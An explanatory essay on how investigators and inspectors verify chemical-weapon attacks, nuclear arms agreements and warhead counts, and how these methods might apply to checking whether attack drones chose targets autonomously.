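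The OPCW created its Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 to examine reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. Its best-known case is the attack on the evening of 7 April 2018 in Douma, a besieged town in eastern Ghouta, where witnesses later counted 43 dead. The OPCW mobilised an eleven-person team within two days, and the team was in Damascus a week after the attack. Syrian and Russian forces had just taken the town, and officials cited mines and armed cells as reasons for delay. On 18 April a UN security party came under fire while scouting the route. The inspectors reached the first site on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

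The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) describes other access problems. Syrian officials would not open some apartments in the building where most victims had died, saying they had no authority to force the locks. The victims had already been buried. Syria set conditions for digging up the bodies, and the OPCW decided against it because so much time had passed. Without autopsies, the inspectors could not tie the victims' symptoms to one particular chemical.

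The inspectors collected 129 samples, sealing those from Douma in front of Syrian representatives and giving Syria a portion of each. A Syrian official also watched the OPCW laboratory divide them. The inspectors sent 44 samples to outside laboratories, starting with those most likely to be informative or to decay.

Chlorine gas soon disperses, so the chemists looked for what it had done to other materials. Their argument eliminated one explanation after another:

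- Conifer wood contains a compound that hydrogen chloride, which chlorine gas forms as it breaks down, turns into bornyl chloride. Two wood samples contained bornyl chloride. But phosgene and cyanogen chloride, two other poison gases, also form hydrogen chloride.
- The wood also contained trichlorophenol. Hydrogen chloride does not produce it, so neither of those two gases could be the only chemical present. Chlorine gas can produce it, as one laboratory showed by exposing wood to the gas, but so can household bleach.
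- At both sites the inspectors saw no sign of bleach. In the bedroom where one of two yellow gas cylinders had landed, the lamps, pipes and drawer handles had all corroded.

The inspectors gave each conclusion its own level of confidence. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, thought it "likely" that the chemical was chlorine gas, and called it "possible" that the cylinders were the source.

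Critics disputed the methods as well as the result. In *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a group of academics objected that the inspectors had merged all the testimony into one account without discussing its gaps and discrepancies, and had considered no explanation other than a chemical attack. Syria and Russia sent long written objections, which the OPCW (2019) answered point by point. In an internal assessment leaked in May 2019, the OPCW engineer Ian Henderson judged it more probable that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* adds that the inspectors had noted evidence of tampering at the site. The criticism about competing explanations was the most useful, and the next investigators focused on those explanations.

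### Naming the attacker

The Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW, which the Security Council created unanimously in 2015, did that for two years. Russia vetoed its renewal in the autumn of 2017, after the joint body had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted to give the task to the OPCW's own staff. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

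In April 2020 an OPCW team attributed three attacks on the town of Ltamenah to the Syrian air force. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* describes one piece of evidence, a chemical in the sarin that linked it to sarin the Syrian government had made. But the team could not establish with enough certainty who had given the orders.

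The team's standard was again "reasonable grounds", which it defined as enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved. That is close to the standard for an arrest warrant. A hostile paper circulated by the United Nations (2020) argued that this wording proved the team had reached no unequivocal conclusion. The standard does allow for doubt, but the team never claimed to be a court and could neither convict a person nor rule that a state had broken the treaty.

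The OPCW team's report on Douma (2023) started from rival explanations. In one, an aircraft had dropped the cylinders. In another, which Syria and Russia favoured, armed groups and rescue workers had staged the scene with bodies from elsewhere, bleach or pesticide, and cylinders carried upstairs. The team asked what evidence each would have left. Anyone staging the scene would have had to reproduce the way chlorine gas spreads through two buildings, without knowing which spots the inspectors would sample. The team also hired specialists who had never worked on the case, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and commissioned drop tests from two institutions. Its experts concluded that the damage to the cylinders was inconsistent with someone placing them by hand.

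The cylinders also had metal cradles with lifting lugs and wheels. These would help a crew push a cylinder out of a helicopter's cargo bay but have no use at a waterworks, so they were evidence that the cylinders had been modified to be dropped from the air. Flight observers recorded five helicopters taking off from Dumayr airbase that evening and circling over Douma, 8 to 15 minutes away by air. None of the six other airbases within range was active. The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

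The OPCW team reached its finding without visiting Douma, because Syria refused access. Syria had also promised to keep the cylinders safe, but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that they had been destroyed. The team examined samples that the earlier mission had taken in 2018. It also tested a piece of concrete that a third party had picked up the morning after the attack, after reconstructing who had held the piece since. The team's head told the Security Council that it drew no inference from Syria's refusal to answer (Oñate (2023), in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*). The team gave up little evidence by doing so, since Syria would probably have refused whether or not it was guilty.

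In 2022, Russia answered the team's questions only by repeating that the member states had exceeded their powers in 2018. Attribution still led the members to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021, and they restored them only in July 2026, after the change of government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

### What would work for drones

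Chlorine is the closest parallel to a drone with recognition software. Both are lawful to own and have permitted uses, so the offence would lie in how somebody used them on a particular occasion. A rule against *attacking* in a certain mode would, like the rule on chlorine, restrict use rather than possession, and inspectors could not enforce it by counting drones in a depot. A drone's missing control receiver, like the cradles on the cylinders, is a modification that suggests how its makers intended it to be used.

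Investigators can detect a chemical weapon from its effects on people and their surroundings, but they cannot detect autonomous targeting this way. Chlorine that kills people also changes the wood and concrete around them, and sarin leaves signs in the blood of survivors. A drone causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the survivors cannot know which it was. The software leaves traces only in a memory chip, if the chip survives, and in recordings that someone else happened to make.

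Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue more broadly, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. That is a serious problem for predicting what a weapon will do. An investigator who arrives afterwards has the easier task of working out what the weapon did on one flight, and a file from a recovered drone can provide part of the answer.

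The evidence is also in a different place. In Ghouta, the blood, craters and rockets were all on the victims' side of the front. The best evidence of who chose a drone's target is the mission settings and the crew's own records, which stay with the attacker. Refusal of access would therefore hinder an investigation into an autonomous attack more than it hindered the one in Douma, where inspectors had at least collected samples before Syria barred them.

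Custody rules for chemical samples also suit a drone's data, and in one respect they work better. A drone's memory can be copied exactly, whereas dividing a soil sample uses it up and the portions may differ. Each laboratory can use a hash to confirm that its copy matches the original. The accused government could have a full copy too, as Syria had its portion of each sample. But custody from the first hour is even more important for data than for soil, because a skilled forger can alter a file without leaving a pattern that reveals the change, while chemists in Douma could rely on the difficulty of faking a gas cloud.

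The Ghouta mission also shows that the power to investigate can exist before a treaty does. The Secretary-General could investigate chemical attacks ten years before the Convention took effect, although a 1925 protocol had already banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could ask for a similar team to investigate drone attacks. Because no specific ban is in force, that team could report what happened but could not call it a violation.

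### What an alleged-use team would collect

A team of about a dozen, similar in size to the one that went to Douma, could cover the work if it included a munitions specialist, a radio engineer, an examiner of embedded computers, a machine-vision engineer and trained interviewers. Someone in the office would also have to watch for cases. The OPCW's Director-General sent the Douma team because staff judged, from news and social media, that the reports of an attack were credible. For drone attacks, an air-defence report that a drone had hit civilians without transmitting would be a better trigger than press reports, since nobody publicly mentioned AI in the Zaporizhzhia strike until weeks later.

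| What to collect | Who has it | How soon it may disappear | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fragments and memory chips, photographed where they lie | Rescuers and bomb disposal crews | Hours | What the drone could do, and perhaps its settings |
| Positions of all similar objects near the target | Nobody, until the team surveys the area | Minutes for vehicles, months for buildings | What else the software could have chosen |
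| Radio and radar recordings | Air-defence units | Days, if units reuse the storage | Whether the drone had a radio link, and its route |
| Video from phones and security cameras | Residents and shops | Days or weeks | Whether the drone turned towards a new object |
| Intact drones from the same wave | The defending army | When someone first switches them on | How the software reacts in a test |
| Mission files, launch records and crew testimony | The attacker | Whenever the attacker chooses | The settings, and possibly the choice itself |

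Ordinary bomb investigations don't include a survey of similar objects. Engineers who want to use a recovered computer to replay an attack need to know what the weapon's camera would have seen as it approached, including the light, the parked cars and any second tank down the road. Someone who arrives early with a camera drone could record most of this in an afternoon.

Laboratories would also need an equivalent of the blank samples that chemists use to catch false alarms. The team could send each laboratory two unlabelled memories, one from the attack drone and one from a drone that a pilot is known to have flown. If an examiner concluded that both drones had selected their own targets, the team could not rely on that examiner's finding about the attack.

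Investigators could then use the grades from Douma to rate capability, setting and event separately. For the July strike in Zaporizhzhia, if custody records tied the readable computer to the fatal drone, a team might report "reasonable grounds" for capability and "likely" for setting. It would have to write that it could not verify the event, as the UN team did for Khan al-Asal.

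## How nuclear agreements are checked without revealing secrets

Nuclear inspectors work for years at sites that governments have opened to them and keep a running account of what is there, whereas the investigators in Ghouta and Douma had to reconstruct attacks after they happened. Some nuclear inspectors also have to check weapons without learning their design. Keeping ongoing records and checking weapons without revealing secrets both matter for drones, because an attacker has military reasons to hide the mission settings and crew records that an investigator would need.

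### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. These countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly measure it (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). These checks, called safeguards, track the material because making it is the hardest step in building a bomb, and because uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation.

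The inspectors' arithmetic is the same as a warehouse auditor's:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between how much nuclear material a plant should have and how much is measured there is hardly ever zero, since every measurement has an error and some material sticks in the pipes. To decide which gaps matter, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. In less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a loss within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year if it would need further enrichment.

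At a big plant, measurement errors can be larger than the amount of material needed for a bomb. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so an annual balance could not reveal the theft of one bomb's worth. Inspectors therefore also watch the material between measurements. They put tamper-evident seals on containers they have measured and cameras over the stores. If a container's seal is intact and the film shows nobody near it, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and it serves the same purpose as chain of custody for evidence.

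Accounts and seals cover only what a government has declared. According to Baker, the original safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting. Later safeguards, which make it easier to inspect suspect sites, have had no known major failure.

### Iran after the cameras went dark

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra checks. It let the cameras run but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. Sabotage at a workshop in Karaj that June destroyed one of the cameras, and inspectors who later examined the remains found that the part that stored the recording was missing. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 cameras. The agency concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge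 about how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not restore it.

Putting the cameras back would not have shown what happened while they were gone. Iran could have built any number of centrifuges in that time and sent them to a site that no inspector knew about.

Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors and Iran restricted cooperation. The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. At that level, 42 kilograms contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so the stock was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to check the stock for five months and had also lost continuity of knowledge of it. American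 and Israeli forces attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026, as Tefera, Kumar and colleagues recount in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*.

If inspectors returned and found 380 kilograms, the missing 60 might be under rubble or in a hidden workshop, and they could not determine which from the accounts. Before the bombing, when inspectors still had continuity of knowledge, a shortfall that size would have been close to proof of cheating.

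### Weapons that look alike

Because satellites can see missiles, submarines and bombers, the United States and the Soviet Union for decades counted those instead of warheads. This method fails when two weapons look the same from above but fall under different rules. The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles under a lower limit than bombers with ordinary bombs, although both could be B-52s.

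SALT II required each country to make the differences between its aircraft visible. Where possible, these were to be "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that determine what an aircraft can do. For example, the Soviet Union was to alter 31 tankers built on a bomber design so that photographs would show they could not drop bombs. The United States marked its cruise-missile B-52Gs by adding a rounded fairing where each wing meets the body. The fairing had no role in launching missiles, so a cheat could have left it off, but one photograph of an unmarked B-52G carrying cruise missiles would have exposed the violation. SALT II never formally took effect. Both sides said they would observe its limits, but the United States stopped doing so in 1986.

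The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its negotiators needed a way to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The treaty allowed American inspectors to X-ray large canisters leaving the factory at Votkinsk. At missile bases they could use neutron detectors, since an SS-20 with three warheads gives off a different pattern of neutrons from an SS-25 with one. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

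The United States therefore had no inspectors to call on when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which it later named as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. On 23 January 2019 it invited foreign military attachés and journalists to a hall outside Moscow and showed them the missile's launch canister beside that of an older, permitted model. An officer said the new missile was 53 centimetres longer because it had a bigger warhead and better guidance. The United States and its main European allies did not attend.

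Russia's display of its 9M729 missile in January 2019 could not have settled whether the missile violated the INF Treaty, even if American officials had attended. A missile's range depends on its fuel and engine, and visitors saw only a closed tube. The American accusation relied on flight tests. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either series of tests could look lawful alone, but together they showed a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. Washington did not publish the tracking data, so outsiders could not check the American account against Russia's. The treaty ended in August 2019.

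Visitors would learn even less from a parked drone than from the canister, because the difference between terminal guidance and machine selection may be one line in a settings file. Records of what the weapon did in tests would be more useful, as they were for the 9M729, if someone neutral could examine them.

### What New START inspectors saw

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its checks reinforced one another:

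- Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a code of letters and numbers that its owner applied and inspectors could read. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of weapons and their locations, and they notified each other when weapons moved. An inspector who found a code at the wrong base had found either a mistake or a violation.
- Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, officers stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and put covers over the contents, and the inspectors counted the shapes. If the hosts said that one of the shapes was not nuclear, the inspectors could hold a neutron detector to it.
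- The governments exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, for up to five launches a year. The country that launched the missiles chose which flights to share.

Inspectors used the neutron test only on objects that were supposed not to be warheads, so if an object really was not one, the result revealed nothing about weapon design. A cruder rule counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

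New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Tefera and colleagues note that this left the two largest arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

### A green light or a red one

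Inspectors can count covered shapes on a deployed missile as warheads only because an object on its nose is probably a warhead. When a warhead is in storage, they see only a container. Sandia National Laboratories' final report on its COGNIZANT project notes that counting delivery systems may not be enough once arsenals become small. Inspectors would then need to identify the warhead itself, but a detailed measurement of its radiation could reveal how to build one.

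An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes or no. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. In the version described in the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), a detector recorded gamma rays and a small computer compared them with the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant there was too little or none. The computer then deleted the measurements.

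Britain and Norway tested the method in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain played the inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Over several days the hosts took the bomb apart and presented its core in a series of sealed containers, and the light turned green all four times. For seals, the inspectors mixed glitter into glue and photographed the pattern, which is easy to check but practically impossible to copy. This let them use seals supplied by the hosts without worrying that the hosts would swap them.

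The exercise also exposed practical problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors could not seal the vehicles to their satisfaction, and at times they outnumbered their escorts, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. More seriously, no measurement could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. A green light showed that the object contained the right material, and the seals showed that the same object had passed through each stage, but a host could have started with a fake containing the right material. Specialists call this the initialisation problem.

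In 2012 the partners tested the barrier on real plutonium, using samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. It calculated the ratio of two plutonium isotopes and reported only whether the ratio was above an agreed threshold, because the exact ratio in a warhead may be secret. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still calls it a research tool. The hosts must be sure that the box does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that the hosts have not rigged the light. The partners wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which was easier to check. Anyone inspecting a drone's software will face a similar difficulty in checking it.

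### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* proposes a way to check warheads without a box that hides the measurements from inspectors. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. The paper uses marbles as an example. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring an equal, secret number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob checks that nine of the pairs match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what that number was because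 he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

For warheads, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) replaced the marbles with neutrons, in calculations only. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a working version and set out the procedure:

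1. The inspector and the host obtain a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps one that the inspector picked from a deployed missile. The host declares that the other items are identical to it.
2. The host privately exposes sets of detectors to neutrons. The detectors are tubes of gel in which passing neutrons create bubbles, and they keep a running total with no electronics to hack. The host gives each tube exactly the number of bubbles that the warhead will later prevent by blocking neutrons.
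3. The inspector chooses the angle of the beam, then decides at random which prepared set goes behind which object.
4. The neutron beam passes through each object into its detectors.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the object matches the reference, every tube holds the same total that it would have held with nothing in the way.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 and a thick part of the real warhead lets through only enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles. The host has put 500 bubbles in the tube beforehand, so the inspector counts about 1,200. If somebody has removed metal and enough neutrons get through to make 900 bubbles, the count is about 1,400. If the warhead is genuine, every tube has about 1,200 bubbles, with some random variation. The inspector could have predicted this before starting, so the result reveals nothing about the object.

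A cheating host could prepare detectors to match a fake, but would then have to guess which object the inspector will test with them. With one reference warhead and one fake, the guess succeeds half the time. Five independent rounds cut the chance of guessing right every time to 1 in 32, which is consistent with a presentation by Glaser (2015) that gives 95 percent confidence after the fifth round. More objects also make the guess harder. With ten objects, and a test that misses a mismatch one time in ten, Philippe and colleagues put the host's chance of escaping detection in a single round at 19 percent.

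The experiment used small cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood instead of a warhead, with seven detectors and a single angle. It tested one genuine copy and four fakes. The copy's counts varied no more than expected by chance. Three of the fakes, one with the pattern reversed and two with a steel cube added or removed, were very easy to detect. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and a genuine object would produce a result like that by chance about once in 77 tests. A real inspection would have to repeat that measurement, because a threshold that caught this fake in a single measurement would also reject some genuine warheads.

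Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the original idea for Sandia in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found two serious weaknesses. First, the method proves that objects are alike, not that they are warheads, so a set of empty containers would all pass. The test therefore depends on the reference warhead, which someone has to guard between inspections for as long as the treaty lasts. Second, secrecy holds only when the test succeeds. If the host puts the warhead slightly out of line, its edges appear in the counts. If the beam fails to switch on, perhaps because of a faulty power supply, even an honest government could reveal the prepared pattern, which is a negative image of the warhead.

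In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025), Sweany, Marleau and colleagues reported an imaging system that correctly accepted matching objects and rejected different ones. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a measurement that uses a mask of unknown composition, so that inspectors can compare a warhead with a "golden copy" without being able to work out the design of either.

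### A passport for every warhead

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose using records alone to follow each warhead through its life, whereas a physical test covers one object on one day. Whenever something happens to a warhead, the country that owns it adds an entry to the warhead's "passport" with the time, place, status, parts, type of work and people responsible. The owner keeps the entry and sends the other country a commitment, a short code that doesn't reveal the entry but would no longer match if the entry were changed.

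To commit to an entry, the owner adds a secret random value to each field and hashes the result. A country has few nuclear sites, so without the random value the other side could hash every site's name and look for a match. The system combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Later the owner can open a single field, such as the location, and use a few of the intermediate hashes to prove that it belonged to the original entry. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain.

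The owner sends a zero-knowledge proof with each commitment, showing that the hidden entry follows the treaty's rules. For instance, a rail journey between two Russian sites might have to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia can't produce the normal proof, so it has to mark the entry as an exception and give a reason, which the United States can accept or ask for talks about. In tests, a proof took about 33 minutes to make, after four and a half minutes of preparation, and about 23 milliseconds to check. Each country could also choose old entries at agreed intervals and demand that the other open certain fields.

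Because neither government trusts the other's cryptography, every hash combines an American function with a Russian one and stays secure if either function is secure. The proofs use a different method that lacks this protection. They depend on public parameters that the countries would generate at the start, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate them could forge proofs undetected.

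A valid proof shows only that the records obey the rules, so it cannot reveal a warhead that was never entered in the database. Perry and Zhukov rely on both countries already keeping their own inventories and needing them to be accurate, since a government that falsifies its warhead records risks losing track of a bomb. Satellites and spies might also detect a mismatch between the records and the actual arsenal.

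### What would carry over to drones

Identifiers would be the easiest nuclear verification method to apply to drones. If every attack drone's computer had a permanent number, and its maker recorded which airframe it went into, examiners could have checked whether the readable computer in the Zaporizhzhia case came from the drone that killed three people. The owner would not have to reveal how the drone worked. An attacker could file the number off, but a treaty could make a missing number a violation, much as an unmarked B-52G would have been.

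Seals would be useful in fewer places on these weapons than in nuclear inspections. An intact seal on a computer's casing shows that nobody opened it, but a crew can load new software through a cable without touching the seal. Seals would mainly help after an attack, on recovered memory chips.

Proof without disclosure could make both sides less reluctant to cooperate by protecting their secrets. An attacker could commit to the mission file before launch, and an investigator could later ask it to open only the field that records whether a person had entered coordinates, marked an object or named a type of target. The rest of the file, including the route and the recognition software, would stay hidden. But the incentive to keep accurate records, which supports the warhead passport, is much weaker here. Losing track of a nuclear weapon is a catastrophe for a government, while an army could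 keep false records of a cheap drone and lose almost nothing.

Material accounting would not work for drones. Nuclear safeguards work because bomb material is scarce and is made in a limited number of plants, and New START covered a few hundred missiles and bombers on each side. Ukraine alone built more than a million small drones in 2024, many in workshops that look like garages in satellite images. The Nvidia module found in the Russian drones is sold openly. Drones also have no threshold equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium, because a single unit with the wrong setting is enough for a violation.

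The political conditions for nuclear agreements also differ from those for an agreement on attack drones. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University to score verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores reflect how many kinds of check an agreement has, how much access inspectors get, whether inspections are automatic, whether inspectors are independent, what the agreement provides for satellites and similar means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. START I, the 1991 forerunner of New START, scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 Iran deal at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, although the weapons it bans could kill on a similar scale. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet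 treaties to symmetry, since both sides had the same reason to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them. Many governments and armed groups use attack drones, so an agreement on them would look more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

The scores measure a treaty's design, and the researchers chose the weights themselves, giving the most to the number of checks and the depth of access. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35 even though it lets observers go anywhere on the continent at any time. A high score also did not guarantee that inspections would continue. The INF Treaty ranks third, but its inspections ended more than a decade before the 9M729 dispute began, and New START had no inspections in its last six years. Records made at the time of each launch would at least still exist after such a gap, though investigators would need the owner's cooperation to open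 them.

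## Inspecting a weapon's software before it is used

New START inspectors could visit a base, open a missile's nose and count its warheads. The equivalent for drones would be to open the computer in the depot and read its software, so that a treaty body knew what a weapon could do before anyone used it. Some of the best arguments against this come from people who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for a treaty. They judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expected governments to find the attempt far too intrusive.

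### Why inspectors can't show that an option is absent

Gubrud and Altmann had in mind the semi-autonomous weapons that a treaty would probably still allow. Such a weapon may find, track and rank targets by itself, then wait for a person's order. An army could make it autonomous with a software switch that removes the wait.

Inspectors can prove that such a switch exists by finding it, but to prove that there is none, they would have to rule out every route through the program that ends in an attack without a human order. Testing the drone won't do this. Suppose the autonomous mode starts only when the mission file contains a certain password of eight letters and digits. There are about 218 trillion such passwords, counting capitals separately, and a test rig that tested a thousand a second would need about 6,900 years to try them all.

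Inspectors could instead read the code, but Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that even clearly written software is hard to interpret, and that its owner may have encrypted or deliberately obscured it. A recognition network has no readable logic, only millions of numbers set by training. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. People can still prove some properties of a particular program if it is short and its author wrote it to be checked.

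Governments would also refuse to show the code, because a rival who knows how a drone recognises a fuel tank can build a decoy. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as a general obstacle, since openness that reassures a competitor may also expose weaknesses in one's own forces.

Even a complete inspection with a clean result could soon be out of date. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that the same aircraft can be remotely controlled or autonomous depending on its control software, so its owner could load a modified version soon after the inspectors left. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries own armed drones.

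The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, also saw no feasible way for states to show one another whether a weapon is autonomous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission wrote that inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, which states were unlikely to grant. It called such arms control "currently technically unverifiable" but urged the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to look for technical solutions.

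Opponents of a ban gain from calling it unverifiable, and Altmann notes that governments have used supposed unverifiability as a pretext in earlier arms control debates. But Gubrud and Altmann, who had the opposite interest, had reached the same conclusion about advance inspection eight years earlier, so it is hard to dismiss. They proposed recording each attack instead, so that a treaty body could check afterwards whether a person had ordered it.

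### Inspecting only what commands the weapon

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, tried to make advance inspection workable by narrowing the question. Inspectors would check whether any AI in a weapon could command the functions that a treaty reserves for people, such as the decision to fire, instead of trying to prove that the weapon contains no AI.

The demand for full access to the code assumes that a weapon is one indivisible program. Mittelsteadt replies that a drone is a set of subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications and weapon release, which often run their own software under a common operating system. The owner and the inspectors would agree in advance on two kinds of zone:

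- A verification zone is a subsystem that the owner opens to inspection. It surrounds any function that AI must not control.
- A quarantine zone is a subsystem that the owner keeps secret, usually including the operating system. Inspectors don't look inside and simply assume that AI controls it.

The inspectors then trace where the commands entering the verification zone come from. If an order to fire can come from a quarantine zone, they can't certify the weapon, whether or not that zone contains any AI. If orders to fire can come only from parts the inspectors have examined, and those orders originate with a person, the weapon passes. The owner can therefore keep any part of the system hidden as long as that part can't make the weapon fire.

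The simplest way to keep the zones apart is to have no wire or radio link between them, so that one can't send the other an order. Otherwise the designers can add a checkpoint, a short program that checks every instruction and blocks those from unapproved sources. Inspectors would then have to understand only the checkpoint and the zone behind it. Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur checkpoint", which would let navigation software pass target coordinates to the weapon but block an order to fire.

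Mittelsteadt concedes that current weapons are often too interconnected to divide like this, so manufacturers would have to introduce the zones gradually in new designs. Opening part of a weapon to outsiders also makes it easier to hack, and sending every instruction through one point may slow the weapon down.

The delay from screening commands looks acceptable. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an isolated program that screens the commands reaching two common open-source autopilots. In an emulated drone, the full setup raised the delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on one autopilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 on the other. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers about 15 centimetres in the larger increase of about 6 milliseconds. The program looks for harmful commands but does not check whether a person sent them.

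### A simple armed drone, part by part

A quadcopter that drops a grenade and flies home for another might have a camera, a computer that recognises objects, a flight controller, a radio receiver, and a small motor that opens the clip holding the grenade. If the motor is wired to the flight controller, and the flight controller takes instructions from both the receiver and the recognition computer, then the computer could trigger the release. The drone therefore fails the inspection, even if its owner swears that nobody programmed the computer to do that.

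To pass inspection, a drone would need a separate receiver for release orders and a tiny controller for the release clip, with no wires from either to the rest of the drone.

| Part | Zone | What the inspector checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and recognition computer | Quarantine | Only that no wire runs to the clip |
| Flight controller and navigation | Quarantine | Only that no wire runs to the clip |
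| Clip, its controller and its receiver | Verification | All the wiring and code, and that the clip opens only on a coded order from the operator's console |
| Release button and the software behind it | Verification | That nothing except a press of the button sends the order |

The table has to include the console because a program on the ground could send a valid release order, and the drone would look the same as if a person had sent it.

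This inspection would show that no software could drop the grenade without a press of the button, but not who chose the target. The quarantined software could choose a lorry, hover over it, and light a lamp on the console, and the operator could press the button without looking at a picture.

Drones that destroy themselves in the attack are harder to inspect. They have no clip to open and attack by flying into something, so the steering acts as the trigger. Under Mittelsteadt's rule, the steering belongs in the verification zone, along with everything that can command it. On a drone with terminal guidance, that includes the tracking software and probably the recognition network. The inspectors would again have to read most of the drone's software, including the part its owner most wants to hide.

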